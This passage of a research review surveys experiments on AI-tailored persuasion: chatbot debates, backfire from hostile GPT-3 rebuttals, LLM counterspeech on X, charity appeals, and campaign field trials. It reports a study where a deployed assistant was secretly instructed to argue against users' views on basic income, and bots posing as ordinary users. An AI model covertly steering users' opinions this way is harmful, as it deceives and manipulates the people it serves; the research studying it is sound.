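Some recent studies of personalised persuasion also lack a generic message for comparison. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) gave 2,877 Americans a questionnaire about their moral values and randomly assigned about half of them to talk to GPT-4o. The chatbot argued for transgender rights by appealing to the values that mattered most to each person, such as fairness or respect for authority. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 SD, depending on the measure, then fell back substantially within a week. The control group had no conversation, so, as Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge, the study can't separate the effect of matching people's values from the effect of talking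 to a persuasive chatbot.

The researchers did find that people whose conversations matched their values more closely tended to change their views more. But participants helped shape those conversations, and someone already open to the argument might have talked more freely about their values, giving the chatbot more information to use. People were also more likely to drop out after being offered the conversation (12.2%) than in the control group (1.5%). The results held up under several statistical corrections for this, but such corrections can only use what the researchers had recorded about the people who left.

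Reviews that pool many studies can't yet fill the gap. Hölbling and colleagues found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people, but only one of their 12 estimates involved personalisation, and it came from the debates run by Salvi and colleagues. The AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), collects randomised trials that test whether generative AI makes people's beliefs more accurate, not whether a tailored message persuades people more than a generic one.

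### More information instead of a better fit

If tailoring adds so little, chatbots must persuade people in some other way, and the best-supported explanation is that they supply a lot of information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned their models one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that produced more checkable factual claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Asking a model to appeal to people's moral values did worse than the basic instruction.

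*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) put this explanation to a harder test by making chatbots compete with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. The chatbots, which included much newer models than those in the earlier experiments, still won. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI's replies and practise against it. They also tested a version of the AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as a debater.

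| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds to reply | Points less persuasive than unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

Once the AI had to write like a person, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The restriction cut the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of claims also predicted persuasiveness better than word count did.

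In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These more personal conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so they may have turned to stories when facts weren't working.

The researchers randomly assigned people to a restricted or unrestricted AI, so the results are strong evidence that the volume of text matters. They are weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade people, because the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims all at once. The claims also did not have to be true, since their total number predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were poor at noticing when the AI had made things up.

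Giving people more information could also achieve some of what tailoring does. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest, as one possibility among several, that more claims make people more likely to come across the argument they are most receptive to. In the tram example, a 300-word reply has room for cost, building work and parking. If worried residents focus on the part that is relevant to them, the council can answer almost everyone's main worry without knowing anything about them. We can't tell from the study whether this happened, because it didn't compare an AI that had personal information with one that didn't.

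Information may be less useful when the aim is to get people to act. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at prompting real political action. In their own fundraising experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI was told to explain what each donation would achieve. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence.

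The opinion changes also faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

If a long reply can make up for not knowing someone's reasons, tailoring should matter most when there is room for only one argument, as in a text message or a short advertisement. The results of *When Information Affects Attitudes* fit this prediction. Each person read an argument against a single belief, and its effect depended on whether that belief was their main reason. A demographic profile would still be a poor way to choose the argument.

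## When do tailored messages push people away or do worse than generic ones?

Tailoring can make a message less effective. In a field experiment on the social network X, replies that a language model wrote for individual hateful posts reduced hate speech less than a stock warning did. It is rarer for a message to backfire than to underperform in this way, and the best evidence of backfire comes from messages that insulted people's most deeply held views.

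### The rise and retreat of the backfire effect

In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting a false political claim sometimes made people believe it more, which they called the backfire effect. *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) traces the idea to earlier studies. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper gave students mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime, and the students reported that their views had grown stronger. Several later researchers who measured attitudes directly, rather than asking students to judge how their own views had changed, could not reproduce the result. In 2006 Taber and Lodge showed students impassioned arguments from real interest groups about gun control and affirmative action, and many ended up with stronger views.

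The usual explanation was motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards the conclusion one wants to reach. People who meet an unwelcome argument think of replies to it, which reminds them why they disagreed. If this were the normal response, tailored persuasion would be especially risky, because it can target the beliefs people care about most.

The original evidence for backfire was narrower than people often assume. In one of their studies, Nyhan and Reifler tried to correct the belief that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq after the 2003 invasion. The correction backfired only among conservatives who rated Iraq as the country's most important issue, a subgroup the researchers picked out after collecting the data.

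Larger studies then failed to find the effect. Kathryn Haglin repeated another of Nyhan and Reifler's experiments, on flu vaccines, and saw no backfire. Wood and Porter saw none in their 2019 experiments on 52 political issues. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments, including one about gun control days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, and found no backfire on average. Nyhan and Reifler joined Wood and Porter on a 2020 study of fact-checks that also did not reproduce the effect. A review that year by Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer left three possibilities open: backfire is hard to produce in large groups, it depends on the particular claim, situation or person, or it does not exist.

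Defenders of the idea could still reasonably object that gun control may be important to the country without being important to a given participant. If people harden their views only on the issues they care about most, an experiment that gives everyone the same topic will mostly miss the effect.

### Attacking people's most deeply held views

Velez and Liu used tailoring to answer this objection. They asked each participant to name a political issue they cared about deeply and say where they stood, then had the language model GPT-3 write arguments about that position. Participants named dozens of issues. In one experiment, 76% had held their view for more than four years.

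The first two experiments used single-sentence arguments. Each participant saw four arguments for their own position, four against it, or two of each. The researchers told half the participants not to worry about accuracy and to think about how each statement fitted their existing beliefs, which should have made it easier to hold on to those beliefs.

People can reject an argument without moving further away from it. In the first experiment, about 9% of the comments people wrote about supportive arguments were dismissive, compared with 25% of those about opposing arguments. Yet their positions didn't harden, and in some conditions they became slightly less certain.

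In the third experiment, GPT-3 wrote each person a one-paragraph "passionate rebuttal" of their position, forceful but civil. People who read the rebuttal agreed less with their own stated position than people who read an unrelated text, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The rebuttals therefore persuaded people on the kind of issue where backfire should have been most likely. The effect was larger among people who knew more about politics, although the theory of motivated reasoning predicts that they will resist most.

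Velez and Liu then made the messages hostile by telling the model to write something "emotionally charged" that "directly attacks what the person said". One participant who wanted free public universities read that the suggestion was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts".

The researchers also changed how they measured attitudes, because most people had already given the highest possible answer on the old scales (a ceiling effect). One new scale, attitude extremity, measures how much people say they would sacrifice for their position. They developed it from questions about things like ending a friendship or going to jail. The other, attitude defence, measures how willing people are to defend their position in, for example, a public interview or a campus speech. The fifth experiment used both new scales and compared hostile messages with civil ones.

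| Experiment | Message | Outcome | Change in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Civil | Agreement with own position | −0.51 | −0.69 to −0.33 |
| 4 | Hostile | Extremity | +0.18 | +0.06 to +0.30 |
| 4 | Hostile | Defence | +0.19 | +0.05 to +0.33 |
| 5 | Hostile | Extremity | +0.20 | +0.06 to +0.34 |
| 5 | Hostile | Defence | −0.02 | −0.20 to +0.16 |
| 5 | Civil | Extremity | +0.09 | −0.05 to +0.23 |
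| 5 | Civil | Defence | −0.22 | −0.40 to −0.04 |

All changes are measured against people who read an unrelated text, so the rise in extremity is a backfire. It appeared in both experiments, with a combined estimate of about 0.19 points and a margin of error of 0.09. In the fourth experiment, the rise was just over half the gap in extremity between the least and most politically knowledgeable people in the control group. The result for defence is less certain because the hostile message raised it in one experiment and left it unchanged in the other.

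It is less clear which part of people's attitudes hardened, because the new scales measure commitment to a position, whereas the scale in the third experiment measured agreement with it. Someone who feels insulted may become more willing to fight for a view without becoming more certain that it is right.

The change of scales also makes it harder to attribute the rise to the hostile tone. Both the tone and the scales changed between the third and fourth experiments, so either could explain the switch from a fall to a rise. Only the fifth experiment used the same scales for hostile and civil messages. In that experiment, extremity also rose slightly with the civil message, but the increase could have been due to chance.

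Velez and Liu compare the hostile and civil messages with the unrelated text but do not report a direct test between them. The hostile message raised extremity by 0.11 points more than the civil one. If the three groups were about the same size, the standard error of this difference is about the same as that of either message's own effect. Using their standard errors gives a rough range of −0.03 to 0.25 for the difference, so the two messages may not differ in their effect.

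On defence the gap is 0.20 points, with a range from 0.02 to 0.38, which just excludes zero. But this gap depends on the hostile message's printed effect of −0.02, which may be a misprint. With the printed standard error of 0.09, that effect would have a p-value of about 0.8, but the paper gives 0.48. If the p-value is correct and the effect was really about −0.06, the gap shrinks to 0.16 and its range includes zero.

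There is therefore fairly good evidence that hostile messages can backfire, but weaker evidence that civil messages are safer on these measures. The experiments also don't show that tailoring caused the backfire, because every message was about the participant's own issue and no group read a generic message, hostile or civil. A generic insulting leaflet about free college might harden supporters of free college just as much. Tailoring adds the ability to find each person's most sensitive issue and attack it.

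### Replies to hateful posts

The clearest shortfall in a real setting comes from an experiment on counterspeech, which means replying to hateful posts to get the people who wrote them to reconsider. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) studied 2,664 X users who had posted something hateful in June or July 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each user to get no reply or one of four kinds of reply. Two kinds were generic and written in advance by the researchers. One warned about the consequences of such posts, and the other appealed to empathy for the people under attack. The other two kinds had the same aims, but the language model Llama 3 tailored them to each post. All replies came from accounts that the researchers had set up to look like ordinary users' accounts.

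Over the next two weeks, the researchers checked whether users deleted the original post, how many more hateful posts they wrote, and how the toxicity of their language changed. An automated classifier counted the hateful posts, and another tool scored the toxicity.

| Reply | Deleted the post | Later hateful posts per user | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Generic warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
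| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |
| Generic appeal to empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Tailored appeal to empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |

After adjusting for users' earlier behaviour, Bär and colleagues estimate that the generic warning led to 1.03 fewer hateful posts per user than no reply, a drop of about 11% (p = 0.022). Users who got the tailored warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who got the generic one (p = 0.032). The tailored warning did worse than the generic one but did not backfire, because users who got it wrote about as many hateful posts as those who got no reply.

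The appeals to empathy backfired on one measure. Users who got the tailored appeal were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post than users who got no reply (p = 0.035). If the groups were of equal size, about 20 people in the tailored group deleted their posts, compared with 38 in the control group. But the generic appeal lowered deletions by almost as much, 2.6 points (p = 0.055), so any harm came mainly from the appeal to empathy or from getting a reply of that kind, rather than from the tailoring. Toxicity, however, rose by 2.8 points more after the tailored appeal than after the generic one (p = 0.048).

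All of these results are fragile. Four of the 18 comparisons were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. But none of the four would remain significant after a strict adjustment for multiple tests, which would require a p-value below about 0.003.

Even if the shortfall is real, its cause is uncertain, because people wrote the generic replies and Llama 3 wrote the tailored ones. The tailored warnings might have failed because they fitted the post too closely, or because Llama 3 writes worse warnings than people do. Bär and colleagues suggest that users recognised the tailored replies as AI-written and felt deceived, but they didn't ask users what they thought. A third set of replies, written by Llama 3 without seeing the post, would have separated the effect of tailoring from the effect of who wrote the reply. The tailored replies drew only on the post, so the experiment can't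 show what happens when a sender draws on a profile of the person.

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* seems to show the opposite. The researchers had a language model reply to 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. The model saw only the comment in the generic version, while in others it also saw earlier messages in the conversation, the commenter's past comments, or both. Nearly 4,800 people rated replies from the generic version and six contextualised ones.

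Raters found four of the six tailored replies less relevant, adequate and persuasive than the generic one. The other two beat it on some ratings. When raters saw only the comment and the reply, the version that used both the conversation and the commenter's past comments did better than the generic one. When they also saw the background, they rated the version that used only the conversation significantly better at persuading the commenter.

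All four of those versions used models that the researchers had trained further on other collections of online conversations or replies to hate speech, and the extra information does not explain their poor results. Given the same comment, conversation and history, the original model always produced a recognisable request or appeal to behave better, while one of the retrained models failed to do so 91% of the time. Between 3% and 13% of the retrained models' replies were toxic, although the raters never saw these. Sending such replies would add to the abuse, whatever their effect on the comment's author.

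The Reddit study doesn't contradict the experiment on X, because the two measured different things. The Reddit raters were bystanders guessing whether a reply would persuade somebody else, and they agreed poorly about which replies were better. In the X experiment, Bär and colleagues measured what people who had posted hateful messages actually did.

### Wrong guesses about the reader

A tailored message can also fail because the sender is wrong about the reader. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* tested this in two studies of charity appeals, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant read six short posts for six cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three included one generic post, one tailored to the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and one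 tailored to someone who differed from the reader on all four.

The first study found a penalty for mismatched appeals. Among people who gave anything, tailored appeals received a share of the money 3.8 percentage points larger than mismatched ones did (range 0.3 to 7.3). Tailored appeals did no better than generic ones, so in this study tailoring exposed the sender to the risk of a wrong guess without any benefit from a right one.

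In the second study, tailored appeals received 13.7% of people's bonuses, generic ones 11.1% and mismatched ones 11.0%, so the penalty for mismatching had disappeared. Ratings were more consistent. In both studies, readers found GPT-4.5's mismatched appeals less persuasive than its generic ones, but this was not true of appeals written by people. Perhaps GPT-4.5 relied more heavily on the profile than people did, which would make its mismatches easier to notice.

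The paper describes mismatched appeals as backfiring, but by the definitions used here it can show at most that they fell short, because every participant saw all six appeals and there was no comparison group that saw none. Total donations may not have fallen either, since money that a mismatched appeal lost could have gone to another charity on the same page.

How much a wrong guess matters depends on what a right guess gains. Suppose a correctly tailored message does g better than a generic one and a mismatched message does c worse. Tailoring is then worthwhile if the sender's guesses are right more often than:

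$$\frac{c}{g + c}$$

In the second study's donations, g is 2.6 points and c is 0.1, so tailoring would beat a generic appeal even if the sender guessed right only 4% of the time. Readers in the same study also rated GPT-4.5's appeals on a seven-point scale, giving the tailored ones 4.93, the generic ones 4.94 and the mismatched ones 4.55. By this measure, tailoring would not help even if every guess were right. A charity should care more about donations than ratings, although people may choose differently when more than 10 cents is at stake.

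A good guess can be a problem too, as when Hackenburg and Margetts's correctly tailored messages about NATO did worse than the generic one.

These experiments probably exaggerate the damage from ordinary profiling errors. The charity appeals addressed an older, religious conservative man as if he were a young, secular, left-wing woman. A commercial profile is more likely to get one or two traits wrong, and the message may not rely on them.

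### Did AI corrections strengthen pseudoscientific beliefs?

Vaccine corrections are a good place to look for backfire because they often go to people who already distrust the source. In *Generative AI for vaccine misbelief correction*, Lu (2025) randomly assigned 1,435 American adults to receive an AI-written correction tailored to their extraversion, one tailored to their pseudoscientific beliefs, a high-quality generic correction, or a message unrelated to vaccines.

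*Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as a backfire in which AI corrections reinforced people's pseudoscientific beliefs. That description is hard to reconcile with the design, because Lu's messages were tailored to people's pseudoscientific beliefs but were meant to correct beliefs about vaccines. Such corrections could work badly on people with many pseudoscientific beliefs without reinforcing those beliefs. The second-hand claim is not enough to establish a backfire.

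Other studies of AI and vaccines have had more encouraging or null results. In *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, 743 vaccine sceptics either read a myth-busting fact sheet or had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT. Their confidence in their beliefs fell by 6.4% after the conversation and by less than 1.9% after the fact sheet. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the difference, since it should affect both groups about equally.

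Tang, Burston and colleagues tested a repetitive bot, a responsive bot and a social media user as sources of corrections to false claims about the HPV vaccine. After people saw a second, related false claim, their beliefs and attitudes to the vaccine stayed stable whichever correction they had seen, so making the bot responsive neither helped nor did harm.

Xi and colleagues had 813 people in China talk to a chatbot about genetically modified food, which many people there distrust. The chatbot was given the person's demographics, their view of how risky the food was, both, or neither. Only the version given both was more persuasive than the generic one, and mainly with people who already saw little risk. Sceptics changed their minds little. No tailored version was reliably less persuasive than the generic one. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the experiment could not compare any version with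 no conversation at all.

### What might drive people away?

Psychologists often attribute boomerang effects to reactance. People who feel that a message is pressing them to give up a choice may reassert their freedom by doing the opposite. Tailoring could worsen this if it makes a message feel harder to escape. A householder might ignore a leaflet urging everyone to install a heat pump but resent one that lists the defects of their own boiler.

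None of the experiments above tested reactance directly, and the results on X fit it poorly. Warning people that hateful posts can damage their reputation puts more pressure on them than asking them to imagine how others feel. Yet only the generic warning clearly reduced hateful posts, while the appeals to empathy made people less likely to delete them. A proper test of reactance would have to vary pressure and rudeness separately, for instance by comparing a polite order with a rude message that leaves the choice open.

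There is more evidence that hostility makes messages backfire. Velez and Liu suggest that people reply in the tone used to address them, so an aggressive argument leads to an aggressive defence. The bystanders who rated replies on Reddit also judged angry ones less persuasive. A well-meaning sender should be able to avoid this kind of backfire easily, since Velez and Liu got hostile messages only by asking for them, but a sender who wants to provoke people could ask for them too.

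Tailoring might also put people off by revealing how much the sender knows, which could have a side effect like the lost trust in the tram example. The experiments in this section provide little evidence on whether this happens, because the senders used information that people had recently supplied or published. Velez and Liu's participants had typed out their views shortly before reading the arguments, the charity study's participants had just given their demographics, and the hateful posts on X were public. The results also don't show whether people were reacting to the use of their data or to the message. A direct test would send the same tailored message to two groups, tell only one which data the sender had used, and measure trust as well as opinion.

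Distrust of the AI may also make tailored messages less effective. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT for three rounds about a misconception they held on economic policy. Some first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party. ChatGPT persuaded them less than it persuaded those who had not read such a message, but the conversations did not backfire. This shows that people's beliefs about a persuader can make it less persuasive, though the comparison is between two introductions to a chatbot and not between tailored and generic messages.

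People who notice bias for themselves may react differently from people who are told about it in advance. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* describes an experiment in which about half of the people who used a politically biased model recognised the bias when asked afterwards. The model influenced them as much as everyone else who used it. The researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the bias, so those who did may have differed in other ways, such as paying closer attention to what the model wrote. Noticing that a chatbot leans one way is also a milder warning than reading in advance that it is biased against your side.

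People can also distrust an AI without thinking it partisan. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, draw on transcripts from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiment on conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible, and one complained that it took anything written down as the truth. Resistance was especially important among the people most invested in their theory. Distrust may explain why a well-argued reply can fail, but the transcripts can't show how often it was the cause, since people who have already decided to reject an argument may look for a reason to dismiss whoever is making it.

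## What happens in real campaigns and everyday chatbot use?

Most experiments on tailored messages and persuasive chatbots pay people to take part, so nearly everybody reads what the researchers send. Outside a study, people delete texts, skip advertisements and ask chatbots what to cook for dinner. A message has to reach people before it can persuade them:

$$\text{average effect} = \text{share who meet the message} \times \text{average effect on those who do}$$

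If a conversation raises support by 10 points among people who have it, but only one person in 50 does, the average gain across everyone is 0.2 points. A survey experiment measures only the effect on people who have the conversation, and may overstate it because people pay less attention when they are busy with something else.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The best test of both factors together is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026. Its authors are Yamil Velez, who had also run the experiments on hostile messages, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled to use a purpose-built chatbot with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, much like the commercial ones. After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided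 3,160 active users into three groups:

- 1,422 people whose assistant had secret instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income, meaning regular cash payments to everybody with no conditions
- 1,106 people with an ordinary assistant
- 632 people with an ordinary assistant who, in the final survey eight weeks later, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view

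The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. They secretly instructed the assistant to wait for a natural opening, make its case in a sentence or two, and do so at most once per conversation.

Basic income came up less often than the researchers had expected. They paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, yet after five weeks only a third of the first group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story to everybody's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and the share who had seen a mention rose to 60%. But some mentions hedged or argued the opposite side, and only 44% of the group ever got a message that clearly argued the intended one.

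| Compared with the ordinary assistant | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% range | 0 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| "Trying to persuade me" | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |
| "Felt biased" | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |

On average, the hidden persuasion barely worked, though it did not backfire. Its effect is statistically significant by the one-sided test the researchers registered in advance, but borderline by the more usual two-sided test. On the question about $1,500 a month, the effect ranges from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

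Rare exposure explains only part of the gap between the two methods. The secret instructions raised the share of people who got the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If they had no effect on anybody else, the effect on the people they reached was 0.034 SD divided by 0.51, or just under 0.07 SD, which is less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments made under secret instructions were also much shorter. When the assistant raised basic income, a typical conversation had 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open one.

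Timing exaggerates the gap too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, whereas some of the hidden arguments were weeks old. The hidden persuasion had an effect of about 0.10 SD among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, and about 0.06 SD among those with an opening in the previous week. This pattern is consistent with fading, but only suggestive, because people sorted themselves into these groups by what they chose to talk about. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect lasted, but they cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small.

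A trial on another topic suggests that secret instructions can shift opinion more when the topic reliably comes up. During the first month, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, it argued that social media benefits mental health, and for the others it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, and by nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero.

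The assistant chose the side opposing each user's view. No comparison group heard the same argument regardless of their views, so none of this measures the benefit of tailoring.

### The side costs of hidden persuasion

Compared with the control group, users of the biased assistant rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them. They were also less willing to recommend it and to keep using it, each by 0.11 SD, or roughly an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. These differences were only just statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests, and the researchers added the questions partway through the experiment. Trust in the assistant did not fall detectably.

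People also did not use it noticeably less, though the weekly payment gave them a reason to stay. The only evidence that hidden persuasion drives users away is therefore what people said they would do.

Hiding the persuasion also had surprisingly little benefit, since by a rough comparison it reduced persuasion proportionally almost as much as it reduced suspicion. The open conversation made people about 12 times as suspicious as the hidden arguments did, and persuaded them about ten times as much.

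Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla point out that a determined company could go further than they did. They deliberately kept the instructions restrained and did not train the model to be more persuasive, although earlier experiments had found that such training works. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks, and the consent form had told them that they might encounter persuasive information. But other features of the study made persuasion easier than usual, including the choice of a subject on which people hold their opinions weakly and the payments for talking to the assistant. In a prominent election, the researchers would expect even smaller effects.

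### Do people come to trust an assistant that knows them?

A personalised assistant might become more persuasive over months if people grew to trust and rely on it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues tested the early part of this process at Google DeepMind. They had 992 people talk to an assistant about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's assistant had access to earlier conversations, another group's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no information about the user.

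People felt closer to the assistant as the days passed and rated it as more competent and useful, but this happened equally in all three groups, so the change came from familiarity rather than personalisation. At the end, participants judged the assistant's suggestions for new uses of a household object, believing that part of their pay depended on choosing workable ones. Some of the suggestions were impossible, and people with a personalised assistant accepted no more of these. Those whose assistant had a memory accepted more of the plausible suggestions, by about half a suggestion on average, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons.

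On the first day, people with either personalised assistant were less inclined to take its advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant that already seems to know you may feel presumptuous, but the assistant with a memory had nothing stored yet. Both personalised versions had extra instructions on how to personalise, which may have made the advice less welcome whatever the assistant knew.

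The most important result for persuasion is that everybody disclosed more about themselves each day, and the number of disclosures in the conversation logs rose about 60% faster with the assistant that had a memory. Yet those users did not describe their conversations as any more intimate. If answering people's own reasons is the most promising kind of tailoring, an assistant that draws out those reasons has an advantage. This assistant wasn't promoting a view, so the study can't show whether the advantage would lead to influence.

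It may be counterproductive for a chatbot to show off what it knows about a user. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a single-session study in which 407 people in Britain judged a budget for flood barriers in an invented city. Participants read the experts' recommendation and then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments. The tailored versions said they would explain them in terms of the person's work, studies or hobbies, and added suitable analogies. Some versions were also warm, with praise and emojis.

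The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone and warmth alone each made the shift about 7 points smaller on a scale from 0 to 100, while an assistant that was both warm and tailored reduced confidence about as much as the plain one. The shortfall does not prove that tailoring backfires, and it may be due to how the answers were written. Tailored answers were about 21 words longer without saying anything more about the budget, and the shortfall was no longer statistically significant once Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability.

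Tailoring had no detectable effect on trust or on people's decisions. With every version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. They had no stake in the outcome and no knowledge of the city, so they had little reason to keep to their first decision. Still, even without personalisation, most of them sided with an AI over experts.

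### A visit that may have cost votes

Political campaigns have faced the delivery problem for much longer. In October 2008 a liberal organisation chose 56,000 Wisconsin voters whom its model rated as persuadable for Barack Obama. Their average support score was 48 out of 100, so this campaign also looked for persuadable people in the middle of the partisan scale. The organisation randomly assigned them to get a home visit, phone calls, letters, some combination of these, or nothing. At the door, volunteers criticised John McCain's economic policies and praised Obama's, unless the voter already strongly supported either man.

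Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers (2016), in *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded*, estimate that the visits lowered support for Obama by 1 to 2 points. The loss was statistically significant in many but not all of their analyses. They are more confident that the visits did not help Obama than that the visits hurt him.

Those 1 to 2 points are an average over everyone on the visiting list, but volunteers spoke to only about 20% of them. If the conversations caused the whole loss, each one would have lowered support by 5 to 10 points. Volunteers left leaflets where nobody answered, so the leaflets may have caused some of it. Even so, 5 to 10 points is a large loss from a short, polite chat, especially since the Obama campaign's phone calls four years later seemed to raise support by about 5 points per completed call. The true loss may well have been smaller, or zero.

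The visits also changed who answered the follow-up poll, which makes the result harder to interpret. The poll reached 12,442 people, but voters who rarely turned out were less likely to answer if they had been assigned a visit. Among respondents, those assigned a visit were therefore 3.4 points more likely than the others to have voted in 2006, two years before the visits. An analyst who looked only at respondents would have concluded that the visits raised turnout in 2008, but the full voting records showed otherwise. Those records don't show whom people voted for, so Bailey and colleagues had to estimate the effect on support under several assumptions about the voters who didn't answer.

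Most campaign persuasion has a smaller effect in either direction. Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments with real campaigns, nine of them their own, and concluded that most persuasion efforts fall short. Campaigns did better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't use party labels to decide.

### Hundreds of advertisements per voter

Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, tested an entire digital campaign, which answers the common objection that field experiments expose people to too little persuasion. Over eight months in 2020, the progressive group Acronym spent $8.9 million on social media advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It targeted voters with middling Trump support scores who paid little attention to politics or were unlikely to have a degree, and randomly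 left some of these voters off its list. The 1.7 million people on the list got an average of 754 advertisements each, at a cost of about $5 per person.

Turnout was almost identical in the two groups, with an estimated effect of −0.06 percentage points (range −0.30 to +0.17). The advertisements seemed to raise turnout by 0.4 points among people leaning towards Biden and lower it by 0.3 among those leaning towards Trump. Both changes would be successes for Acronym, so the drop among Trump leaners isn't a backfire. That drop alone could easily be due to chance, but the 0.7-point difference between the effects on Biden and Trump leaners is statistically significant (p = 0.036).

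If both estimates are right, the campaign brought out roughly 1,800 more Biden leaners and kept home about 1,300 Trump leaners across five states. Aggarwal and colleagues had planned to compare people by party registration, but that was missing for 72% of them, so they used the support scores instead. The difference is therefore a little less convincing than one they had fully specified beforehand. They also could not measure whom people voted for, and the advertisements may have changed some votes without changing turnout.

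### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 American midterm elections, campaigns began handing text conversations to chatbots. A Republican strategist quoted in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) said that a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One company, Convos, bases its chatbots on the candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points (Deseret News, 2026). It had worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and had about 50 by July 2026. Clients rarely want publicity, so nobody knows how many campaigns used such tools.

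Some did so reluctantly. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel listened to. The chatbots also record what each voter cares about, and some try to change voters' minds. Even if a chatbot persuades nobody, the campaign can therefore benefit by learning what to put in its next message.

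Few texts lead to a conversation. Vector Political, another company in this business, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. It says some people talked to its chatbot for hours. The trade magazine Campaigns & Elections reports that many voters now ignore political texts and that phones have begun to filter them. Ordinary campaign texts raise turnout only slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*.

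CBS News reports that early research suggests AI conversations with voters can work. But no published randomised test seems to have measured whether the 2026 campaigns' own conversations changed any votes. Counts of replies and long chats don't show whether votes changed, because people who chat with a candidate's bot may already like the candidate.

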